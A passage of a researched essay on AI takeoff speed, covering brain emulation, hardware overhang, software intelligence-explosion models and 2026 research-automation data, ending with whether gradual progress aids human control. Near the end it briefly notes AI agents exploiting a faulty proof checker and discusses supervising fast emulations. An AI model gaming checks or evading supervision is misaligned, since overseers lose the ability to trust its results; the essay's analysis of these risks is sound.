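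Hanson objected that if customers would pay $100 an hour for an emulated engineer, using that engineer for internal research would cost the company $100 an hour in lost revenue, however little the electricity costs. He added that rivals with money could invest in research too. Shulman answered that at first they couldn't buy the same kind of researcher, because only the leading team would know how to make a cheap one. The team would also have good reason to keep its design private, and selling emulations might leak it.

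Hanson's objection is good evidence that profits alone don't guarantee a growing lead, but it has less bearing on how fast the change would be. If twenty companies shared the technology, the total number of emulated researchers could still rise as fast as their owners could find hardware, even if no company got far ahead.

### Which requirement for emulation comes last

Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, says an emulation needs fast computers, detailed scans, and good models of how each type of brain cell responds to its inputs. How abrupt the change would be depends on which of the three arrives last.

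| Last to arrive | Spare hardware when the first emulation works | Likely warning |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Almost none | Slow, very expensive emulations come first |
| Scanning | Possibly enough for thousands of copies | Laboratories visibly buy microscopes and scan larger brains |
| Understanding of brain cells | Possibly enough for thousands of copies | Little, unless models of small brains improve step by step |

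If computing power is the last requirement to be met, people might have years to prepare. During the 2008 debate, the economist James Miller pointed out that a group with $300 million could rent roughly $3 billion worth of hardware for a thousand hours, just long enough to prove that its emulation worked. The emulation might need ten seconds to do one second of human thinking. It would have no commercial use, but everyone would know that cheaper and faster versions were coming.

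If scanning comes last, the date may be fairly predictable, because laboratories can work out how long their microscopes will take. The number of copies could still jump when the scan is finished and the model runs, since one good scan is enough for any number of copies. If understanding comes last, even the date is hard to predict. Laboratories might already have finished scans and lack only a rule for how synapses change during learning.

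In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson expected computers and scanners to be ready within a few decades and thought that models of brain cells might well take longer. By Shulman and Sandberg's reasoning, an abrupt change is more likely if the cell models come last. Sandberg accepts this and notes that emulations would have the same hardware overhang as AI if neuroscience were the bottleneck. He nevertheless suggests speeding up work on scanning and neuroscience, hoping that emulation will arrive while hardware is still the limiting factor.

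That hope looks weaker now, at least if simplified neurons are enough, because computing power is much closer to what an emulation needs than scanning or knowledge of learning rules is. If computing power per dollar keeps growing 1.5-fold a year until 2048, around Schons's optimistic date, it will grow about 7,500-fold, and the hour of computing that now costs $40,000 will cost about $5. The first emulation could then be cheap enough to copy immediately.

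Memory is the tighter limit on an emulation, and its speed has grown only 1.6-fold every two years, which could reduce this overhang considerably. At that pace, memory would be about 176 times as fast by 2048. If chips cost the same as now, an hour of emulation would then still cost about $230, which is expensive for most work but probably not for research.

The level of biological detail matters even more. If an emulation has to track small molecules as well as electrical signals, it needs about ten million times as many operations as one built from simple neurons. Getting that much more computing power for the same money would take about 40 years at the usual rate of improvement. Computing power might then be the last requirement to be met, which gives the people who expect emulation to be hardest the best reason to expect a gradual change.

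### How fast an emulation economy would grow

Hanson bases his estimate of what would happen next on economic history. He divides the human past into three eras, each with a roughly steady rate of growth. The number of hunter-gatherers doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy about every 900 years, and the industrial economy about every 15 years. Growth therefore sped up about 250-fold when farming began and about 60-fold when industry began.

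Another change of the same size would shorten the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson's article in IEEE Spectrum gives a week to a month, which is faster than its figures imply. In his 2012 talk, he said that the economy could double every month, every week or even faster. *The Age of Em*, his book about emulations, gives a few weeks. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later version in which the economy doubles every few months or faster, after a transition lasting roughly a decade.

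Two earlier transitions are weak evidence for a forecast, as Hanson partly acknowledges, but he also makes an economic argument that doesn't require any mind to be more intelligent than a person. Factories can make computers much faster than families can raise and educate workers. The price of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown, so once computers do most of the work, the price of labour would fall at that faster rate. A larger computer industry would also find improvements more quickly.

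The argument is less convincing about physical goods. For the whole economy to double every month, companies would have to double their output of chips, electricity and buildings every month too. Emulated engineers could design better factories, but people or machines would still have to build them.

Hanson's historical comparison also suggests that if the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, relative to the growth rates involved, the economy would be doubling annually within three years of the first clear departure from the trend. It might then grow a millionfold in two more years, which is twenty doublings, or one about every five weeks. People would have only the first three years of this roughly five-year process to get used to it.

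Emulations themselves might find the change much less abrupt. Hanson assumes that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, up to millions of times human speed. An emulation that runs a thousand times as fast as a person experiences about 83 years in a month. To that emulation, an economy that doubles every month would seem to grow more slowly than today's economy does to us.

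### A brain-like algorithm that needs few chips

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, made a modern version of the argument in 2025. He doesn't expect today's language models to become superintelligent, but he thinks somebody will eventually discover a different learning algorithm, closer to the human brain's, that will need far less hardware.

Byrnes's evidence that such an algorithm exists is the brain. The cortex, its outer layer, consists of about 100 million broadly similar units, and the genome that specifies them is small. Like Yudkowsky, he points to how little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. He concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that AI researchers haven't found.

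He guesses that a program with this core could match a person's ability and speed on a single gaming GPU. The guess is bold, but it fits Moravec's old estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions a second, which is roughly what a good gaming GPU can do. Byrnes also expects training to take a thousandth of the computing power used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, or about 2 × 10²² operations. Ten data-centre chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second could do this in just over three weeks.

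If Byrnes is right, the chips that companies bought for language models are an enormous hardware overhang. He expects them to be enough to run hundreds of millions of copies of a human-level AI. He thinks getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence would take two years at most, and perhaps no more than 30 person-years of research. Unlike many earlier predictions of an abrupt takeoff, his doesn't depend on AI improving itself.

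The claim that so little work would remain rests on a contrast with language models. A language model easily picks up human knowledge by imitating text, so it becomes useful early but then has trouble going further. The new kind of system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did. Byrnes can't think of an obstacle that would keep such a system from superintelligence but still let it do something impressive. On this view, the hardest problems would already be solved by the time outsiders noticed the system.

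Critics reply that the method would first appear in a weaker form. An early version might need a thousand times as much computing power as a brain, so companies would run it on their largest clusters well before anyone could run it on a gaming GPU. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, closing a thousandfold gap would take more than six years. A simple core doesn't guarantee quick progress either. The central ideas of a language model fit in about 30 pages, but researchers needed years to get from those ideas to today's systems.

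Developers could also combine an early version with language models, or train it partly on human writing, so that it became useful sooner and improved more smoothly. Byrnes doubts this would work. When people hear something they don't understand, they ask what it means, and he thinks a reflex to repeat it instead would get in the way of learning. His critics answer that people learn partly by imitation, and that language models trained on miscellaneous code also get better at other tasks.

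Evolution gives the critics some further support. The brain evolved through small changes that were mostly useful at the time, so a partial copy of its algorithm should be useful too. But engineers don't have to rediscover the parts in the order they evolved, so their partial copy may be useless, just as a copy of a steam engine may do nothing until the last piece is in place.

Go gives a rough measure of the gap between skilled and superhuman performance. One estimate, based on an early version of AlphaZero, is that a system needs 30 to 300 times as much computing power to go from a skilled player's level to far beyond the best human. A company already using every chip it could get would need 18 months to two and a half years to close that gap, if effective compute grew tenfold a year. A company that had reached the skilled level on ten chips could close it by moving the program to 3,000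 chips it already owned.

The critics are therefore right about speed if the first impressive version needs a whole data centre to run, and Byrnes is right if it needs only a few chips. Past progress in AI supports the critics, because most gains in efficiency have come from many small improvements. But Byrnes's scenario concerns a kind of AI that nobody has built, so past progress can't rule it out.

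### Scarce chips and plentiful copies in 2026

When Sandberg wrote in 2010, hardware had improved much faster than AI, so ideas seemed to be the limit on AI progress. In 2026 the leading companies buy as many chips as they can, and chips and memory are both scarce. Hardware now looks more like the limit, in which case the first AGI would leave its makers with little spare computing power.

But that case rests on the assumption that building the first system takes about as much computing power as running one copy. This is roughly true of an emulation, because the copied brain has already done its learning, but a language model takes far more computing power to train than to run. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, while producing a token takes about two. A company that trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days could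 in principle use the same chips to produce 45 trillion tokens in the next 100 days. That is enough to run about 100,000 copies around the clock at 50 tokens a second each.

Real systems would support fewer, because running a model strains memory more than training it does. Even a tenth of that number would match the 10,000 agents OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem. A developer can therefore be short of chips for training its next model and still have enough to run a very large number of copies of the current one.

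Scarce hardware does limit what the developer can do with that workforce. Chips that run research agents can't serve paying customers at the same time, which is Hanson's point about the real cost of an emulated engineer. A company also can't double its copies every few weeks if memory factories need years to expand. The overhang lets the developer run many copies of a new model at the start, but growth after that depends on new hardware and better software.

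Starting with so many copies hasn't produced an abrupt takeoff so far, partly because each model replaces an earlier one that companies were already running in many copies. Each release makes the existing workforce somewhat better, but doesn't expand it from one to 100,000 overnight. A takeoff could still be abrupt if a single software update added a missing ability, such as continual learning, that companies could install on their existing hardware without needing many more chips.

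## Whether progress stays gradual once AI does AI research

A shortage of chips limits how many copies of a model a company can run, but better algorithms get more work out of the same chips, and AI systems now help write those algorithms. If each improvement brings the next one sooner, progress could accelerate even without more chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calls this a software-driven intelligence explosion. The paper concentrates on software because a company can put a better model to work on research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years to manufacture and install.

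Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which counteracts the effect of a growing AI workforce. Whether AI research speeds up or slows down depends on which grows faster, the AI workforce or the difficulty of the work.

### How long each doubling takes

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 paper by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, reduces this contest to a single number, *r*. It is how many times software doubles when cumulative research doubles, where "software" means how much useful work a fixed stock of chips can do. If a field has used 1,000 researcher-years so far and the next 1,000 double its software once, *r* is 1.

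Each doubling of software then requires 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. If AI does all the research, each doubling of software also doubles the workforce, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Dividing the extra work by the extra workers gives

time for a doubling = 2^(1/*r* − 1) × time for the previous doubling

If *r* is 0.7, each doubling needs 2.7 times as much research as the last, but the workforce has only doubled, so the doubling takes about 35% longer. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling needs only 1.8 times as much research as the last, so twice the workforce finishes it in about 11% less time. In the table, the first doubling takes six months.

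| *r* | 5 doublings (32-fold) | 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 20 doublings (about a millionfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.9 years | 27 years | about 550 years |
| 1.0 | 2.5 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 2.0 years | 3.1 years | 4.1 years |
| 1.9 | 1.4 years | 1.7 years | 1.8 years |

For roughly the first two years, an outside observer could hardly tell 1.0 from 1.2. The difference becomes obvious only later, so an explosion would be hard to predict from the early data.

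At *r* = 1.2 the equation fits infinitely many doublings into about four years and seven months, which no real process can do. Davidson and Houlden's more detailed 2025 version of the model also required them to estimate how far software is from its limits and how much effort researchers waste when many of them work in parallel. Ord adds that growth can't approach a vertical line on a graph unless the time per improvement cycle shrinks towards zero. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more. Developers can avoid some of that wait by training an existing model further, but nobody knows how much improvement this can produce. Ord expects any period of faster-than-exponential growth to end when developers can't shorten the cycle any further, though software might have improved a great deal by then.

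### Estimates of *r*

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research effort has grown. If efficiency and research effort both triple every year, *r* is 1. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) makes a new estimate and compares it with earlier ones, including those of Erdil and colleagues (2024) and of Ho and Whitfill (2025).

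| Estimate | What it measures | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the computing needed to run a model | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1–4 |

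Most of the central estimates of *r* are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below 1. Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. If the first doubling takes six months, the simple equation gives a similar 1.6 years for *r* = 1.9, but more than four years for *r* = 1.2. For progress to speed up tenfold in a year and a half with *r* = 1.2, full automation would also have to make research much faster from the start.

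The inputs to these estimates are poor. Tadepalli measures research effort by the number of staff at AI companies, which has grown about 2.3-fold a year, but those companies were also buying far more computing power for experiments. If the extra computing power produced much of the progress, adding researchers without adding computing power would achieve less than the estimates suggest.

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary even more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for everything that goes into a leading model. If research effort triples each year, the first figure implies an *r* of about 0.4, which means progress fades, and the second implies an *r* of about 2.1, which means it accelerates explosively.

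All the estimates also describe research that people did. AI researchers might duplicate less work than people do, or they might duplicate more, because copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. Even an estimate that is correct for the past could be wrong a few doublings later.

### Many weak researchers or a few strong ones

In the simple model, more researchers can substitute for better ones. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

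Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much work each chip does on those tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, because neither can replace the other. If people still have to do a tenth of the work, and no other task can stand in for theirs, research can never go more than ten times as fast as it did with people alone, however quickly AI does the rest. If AI learns to do every task but becomes no more efficient, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the AI workforce doesn't grow.

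Tadepalli estimates the growth in capability from measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI system has a 50% chance of finishing. Since 2023 this length has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli combines that trend with the distribution of task lengths in METR's set of 96 tasks, and finds that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that people still have to do. Two doublings would leave them with 16% of what they do now.

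With a separate *r* for each kind of progress, the central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, and both values of *r* exceeded 1 in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges reflect noisy data about the past. A firmer result is that efficiency had the lower *r* in 80% of the simulations. AI may soon be able to do most research tasks, but chips may not get more productive quickly enough for progress to keep accelerating.

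The capability estimate is probably the more generous one. It assumes that METR's tasks are a fair sample of AI research, and that a system able to do one ten-hour task can do any other. Research includes short tasks that AI does badly, such as noticing that a result looks suspicious. A few of these could hold up a project even if AI did everything else well.

### Whether thought can replace experiments

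AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as people or programs to think of them. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to test 1,000 ideas a month, and a million AI researchers propose 100,000. The laboratory can test only the 1,000 it judges best. If better thinking can't replace experiments, adding AI researchers soon stops helping.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far staff and computing power can replace each other. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and estimated the elasticity of substitution from how each company's mix of the two changed as computing got cheaper relative to wages. An elasticity above 1 means companies can readily replace one input with the other, while an elasticity below 1 means a shortage of either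 holds back the whole project.

Their first model gave an elasticity of 2.58. At that value, if wages double relative to the price of computing power, companies use about six times as much computing power per employee. That would support the case for an explosion, since it suggests that companies can freely substitute employees and computing power for each other.

Their second model accounts for the growing size of AI models. An experiment that was informative in 2016 might be uninformative about a system thousands of times larger, so Whitfill and Wu counted how many experiments near the size of the latest models each company could afford. They estimated an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments, and an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves,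 which they consider fairly implausible.

We can't tell from the data which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for the computing power that companies used in research, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second model, this assumption implies that the number of large experiments never changed, which makes the result especially fragile. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which final training runs took only 10% of research and development computing and experiments took the rest.

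Eth and Davidson answer the bottleneck argument by arguing that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. This helps if researchers can keep learning from experiments of a fixed size. If they need experiments close to the size of the latest model, a twofold gain in efficiency also makes that model twice as powerful, so the number of useful experiments they can run stays the same.

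Another reply is that small experiments can be enough. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, a laboratory can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-size test. Whitfill and Wu accept this but point out that a constant advantage doesn't change whether growth explodes. For that, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments in some cases, and that more research might improve the predictions.

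Some past algorithmic improvements may also have depended on growth in computing power. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that algorithms had improved faster for large models than for small ones. A method that works well only in a huge training run is of little use to a company that can't afford one. If the number of chips stopped growing, part of the historical rate of algorithmic progress would probably disappear, and estimates of *r* that ignore this are too high.

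### Growth that spurts and then slows

AI might speed up only some parts of its own development. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could cause a temporary spurt. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper. The total cost only halves, because the other process costs as much as before. Progress looks explosive while the first process is getting cheaper, then slows until AI can help with the second.

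Some kinds of improvement also have little room to continue. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, better use of the chip can at most double its efficiency. AI is likely to help most where a computer can check the result quickly, as in this kind of tuning. Better designs for the whole network take longer to check but have more room for improvement.

Even if the takeoff as a whole lasted decades, a tenfold improvement in a year followed by a long plateau would be abrupt for anyone who had to deal with the new systems.

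### Feedback through factories and the economy

Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model, the source of the three-year estimate discussed earlier, included chip research and growing spending on chips as well as software, and it let AI take over human work in stages. Eth and Davidson later examined whether software progress alone could cause an explosion before any of those slower processes could contribute.

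In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) include the wider economy. In their model, a discovery in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Software research therefore doesn't need an *r* above 1 by itself, because feedback from other industries can make up the shortfall.

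In a simple simulation, they automated all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Within six years, output reached a mathematical singularity, the point at which their equations give infinite growth. They find that hard-to-automate tasks don't prevent this if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough. Six years from automated software research to a singularity could count as gradual by LessWrong's definition, but most of the change would come near the end.

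An earlier article from Forethought estimated the chance that each of three feedback loops could sustain acceleration without the others. The estimates were about 50% for software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. The loops that seem most likely to work are also the slowest, because they need new equipment and factories. If software research stalled, chip production could still accelerate progress, but over years.

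In a review of economic research on the subject, Trammell and Korinek also find the case for rapid growth stronger when machines can make more machines. Fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even without automated research. Automated research would speed up the rise but might not cause it alone.

### What companies measured in 2026

The most direct evidence about research automation comes from AI companies. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's researchers divided the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and had the company's own models rate how far AI had automated it. Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders can't check whether the categories or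 the scores are reasonable.

A rise from 1% to 26% in five months is very fast, but it speeds up research by much less than 26 times. If AI did that 26% instantly and people took as long as before on the rest, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do half of the work to double the speed in this way, and 90% to raise it tenfold.

In practice AI also helps people with the work they still lead, so the total effect could be larger. Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI assistance made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast, as summarised in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

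Code output has grown far more than research speed. According to an October securities filing reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026), Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Research speed had not yet doubled in August, so the amount of code is a poor measure of progress. AI can write long programs that a person would have written more briefly or not thought worth writing. The figures do show that typing code no longer limits Anthropic's researchers, who have to spend their time on something else, such as deciding what to try, waiting for experiments and checking the results.

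Choosing experiments well matters especially if computing power is the bottleneck, because better experiments yield more knowledge from the same chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. An AI model or a human expert designed the experiments and drew conclusions, and the same coding agent ran everyone's experiments, to separate judgement from programming skill. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. The leading models' efficiency on this test has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

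This is the best evidence so far against a hard compute bottleneck, since a laboratory that needs fewer than half as many experiments can do more than twice as much research. If the trend continued, AI would also meet Whitfill and Wu's condition that it keep getting better at learning from limited tests. But eight tasks are a small sample, and the experts were recruited for a trial, so they may have known the problems less well than a company's own specialists. Also, the researchers who set the tasks had already decided which questions were worth asking.

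Other tests of judgement show a smaller advantage, or none. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Claude suggested the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. It reports that Claude's choice was at least as good as the human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The human choices may have been worse than usual because these points were difficult.

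*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to judge which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. AI therefore seems to be better at choosing experiments when a task has a measurable result than at deciding which projects deserve attention. If its ability to choose projects improves slowly, people could keep directing research for years, while AI completes each project much faster.

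### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues combined several of these measurements to test whether AI progress already sustains its own acceleration. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places many AI tests on one scale. By their figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. The acceleration sustains itself only if those 4.5 points make researchers roughly twice as productive, or about 15% more productive per point.

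They then estimated the actual effect. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to programmers was still uncertain. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. To reach 15% a point, the gain would have had to be more than ninefold.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it comes from people's judgements of their own productivity. If AI had only doubled the speed of research over those 16 points, the gain would be 4.4% a point. But they also think the effect of each point is growing, and an average since early 2025 would hide any recent increase. Chan and colleagues go further, saying newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

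The 15% threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. If they instead become ten times as efficient, an estimate the paper also cites, and research effort grows at the same rate as before, the threshold falls to about 7%. A fourfold productivity gain would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but a twofold gain would not. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, each unit of it is producing less progress, and the threshold is higher than 15%.

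So the feedback probably wasn't strong enough to sustain itself in mid-2026, but the margin is too small and the data too weak to say how long that will last.

### Why the economy hasn't shown it

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff requires four years in which world output grows by about 19% a year, but growth is still close to its usual 3%. A rise in growth would be hard to interpret at first, because spending on building data centres counts towards output before their computers have produced anything.

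Productivity is a better guide to what AI contributes. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* that output per hour had grown 2.1% from a year earlier, a rate at the low end of the range for the past two years. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said that AI had had no effect on their company's productivity or employment over the past three years.

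These figures don't show that AI research is progressing slowly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help to produce everything else. A system could keep getting better at tuning neural networks, and use that skill to improve itself, while remaining a mediocre lawyer or site manager. Its broad capabilities might improve later, for example if it discovered how models can learn continually, and the economic effects could then follow quickly.

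The AI industry's small size also delays the signal. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $100 billion a year by July 2026, roughly a tenth of one percent of world output. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. If the two companies' revenue kept tripling and all of it were new output, it would add only about one and a half percentage points to world growth in the year to July 2029. Growth wouldn't come near 19% until 2031 at the earliest. This is only a rough guide, because revenue understates AI's value to users and includes business that AI takes from others. But Kokotajlo expects AI to replace programmers at the leading company by late 2027, and on that schedule research could speed up sharply before the growth figures moved.

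Christiano's test may therefore give its warning too late if the acceleration starts inside AI companies. Measures of research would give an earlier one.

### Measurements that could settle the argument

Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs combined. Researchers can estimate this rate by tracking how much computing power a model needs to reach a fixed score on a test. That amount has recently fallen about threefold a year on one test of graduate-level science, but the estimate comes from a few models whose developers published their weights. AI companies could make the same measurement for their best systems.

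Several other measurements over the next year would help to separate the two sides.

| Measurement | Result that favours acceleration | Result that favours gradual progress |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power needed for a fixed task | Falls faster each year although research spending grows no faster | Keeps falling about threefold a year, or slows |
| Gain in research productivity for each point on the capabilities index | Rises above about 15% | Stays at 9% or less |
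| Extra AI researchers with no extra chips for experiments | Research speeds up nearly in proportion | Research hardly speeds up |
| Technical advances that AI makes with little human help | Include new model designs and training methods | Are mostly code and tuning that a computer can check |

The third would test the compute bottleneck directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. Using AI labour in place of people would make the trial cheaper. An even cheaper option is for companies to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Managers' guesses are weaker evidence than a trial, but they would improve on a dataset of 27 observations.

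Companies would also need to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on the last of these. Without that data, faster progress could just reflect higher spending, in which case the speedup would end when the money ran out.

TasteVal offers a check for which the only new data needed from inside the leading companies is an estimate of their overall research speed. If AI's efficiency at choosing experiments keeps doubling every three months, by October 2027 it will be about 37 times that of the best human attempts. If that happens and research at these companies is still less than twice as fast as it would be without AI, something other than the choice of experiments must be holding it back.

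## Whether a gradual route gives people more control

People who prefer a gradual takeoff usually think it would be safer. They expect to see weak systems before powerful ones, to correct mistakes while they are still small, and to have time to change laws and habits. According to LessWrong's *AI takeoff*, Vernor Vinge and Hans Moravec thought a soft takeoff would be safer than a hard one and easier to engineer, though the page quotes neither of them. An older version, LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff*, also includes the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

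### What Vinge and Moravec wrote

Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought a soft takeoff would be safer. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, he said a hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious precursors. He compared it to an avalanche or an earthquake, and doubted that anyone could plan for it. He saw many reasons for hope if the change was soft, and referred his audience to books by Kurzweil and Moravec. In Think:Act Magazine's *Should we fear AI and singularity?* (2018), he called the speed of the transition perhaps the most dangerous issue, and said a soft takeoff would give planners "time to guess which way to jump". That benefit is modest, because they could still guess wrong.

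The claim about engineering is harder to find in Vinge's work. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that amplifying human intelligence was very likely "a much easier road" to superhuman intelligence than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems. But this comparison doesn't address whether a slower transition would be easier than a fast one. He hoped that amplification would also prove clearly safer, but admitted that he couldn't show it. In 2005 he added that amplification might not slow the transition, though it could help researchers keep up with events.

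Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, expected robots to improve gradually, with a new generation each decade, from reptile-like abilities in the 2000s to human-like reasoning in the 2030s. But his argument for safety relied on law and design. Voters would keep the power to tax robot companies, and engineers would build all of corporate law into the machines' motives. He expected a period of tuning because the machines might interpret those laws creatively.

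In a 1995 exchange with a *Wired* interviewer, preserved by Elon University, Moravec agreed that this system was fundamentally unstable and said everything would depend on how people created it. In the *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998), he said people should steer the evolution of machines because competition made it practically impossible to stop. He also thought that producing artificial offspring that far surpassed humanity would be humanity's greatest success, so he is an odd authority to cite in favor of keeping people in charge.

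### Why time alone is not enough

A gradual takeoff is safer only if people learn something between steps. If each of twenty steps carries a 1% risk of disaster, the total risk is about 18%, the same as one leap with an 18% risk. If developers learn enough from each step to cut the next step's risk by a tenth, the total falls to about 8%.

Small steps can also make people less careful. Before the first nuclear test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could set the atmosphere alight, because after the test it would obviously be too late to check. A long series of slightly better AI models has no such obvious moment. Each harmless release makes the next warning sound more alarmist, and as a society comes to depend more on AI, it will be less willing to switch the AI off.

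### How the routes compare

An emulation would start with human motives if the copy was accurate enough. *Superintelligence 27* summarises Bostrom's doubts about this advantage. Copying a person's values might take more detail than copying their ability to do a job, and people aren't always nice. We also know how people behave, but not how they would behave after engineers had altered their brains.

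Employers would be tempted to make such alterations. Suppose a company makes 1,000 copies of a worker, changes each one slightly, keeps the ten most productive and repeats the process. After several rounds it has selected strongly for output, with no safeguard for honesty or kindness. Supervision would also be difficult. If an emulation runs 1,000 times as fast as a person, a supervisor who checks on it once a day leaves it alone for nearly three years of its own time. But its owners could pause it, restore an earlier version, or try a change on one copy first.

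Nobody could copy enhanced people or speed them up, and society would have about two decades to watch each generation grow up. But Vinge worried in 1993 that enhancement would create "a rather sinister elite". In his 2005 talk, he took seriously a friend's argument that evolution left humans with violent instincts that a machine designed from scratch might lack. As a remedy, he proposed encouraging public research and letting as many people as possible benefit.

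Moravec thought a radically enhanced person could be seriously dangerous, because no built-in law would bind them. He proposed letting people on Earth improve themselves within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted more would have to give up their vote, their income and the right to live on Earth, in return for enough money to settle in space.

Enhanced people would also hasten AI, since some of them would work on it. In *time will tell*, Marshall asked Vinge why superintelligent humans wouldn't stop the machines from rising. Vinge replied that this would be very difficult even for them, partly because other materials probably allow much larger and faster minds than biology does. He valued the human-based routes because they would let people guide the transition. Enhancement could therefore put more capable people in charge of AI, but they would still have to make it safe.

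Software is the easiest of the three to test in stages, because developers can compare each version with the last and withdraw the new one if something goes wrong. But software doesn't start with human motives. Language models learn human concepts and manners from human writing, yet a system can describe honesty well without being honest. Good test scores can also mislead, as they did when AI agents exploited a faulty proof checker.

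Vinge doubted that developers could solve this with built-in rules. He thought any rules strict enough to work would make a machine clearly less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous ones. Moravec expected law-abiding robot companies to suppress outlaws together, by refusing to deal with them or by force. That could work only while the law-abiding companies were stronger. A gradual takeoff helps here because they are more likely to stay stronger if no system suddenly gets far ahead.

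### One dangerous transition or two

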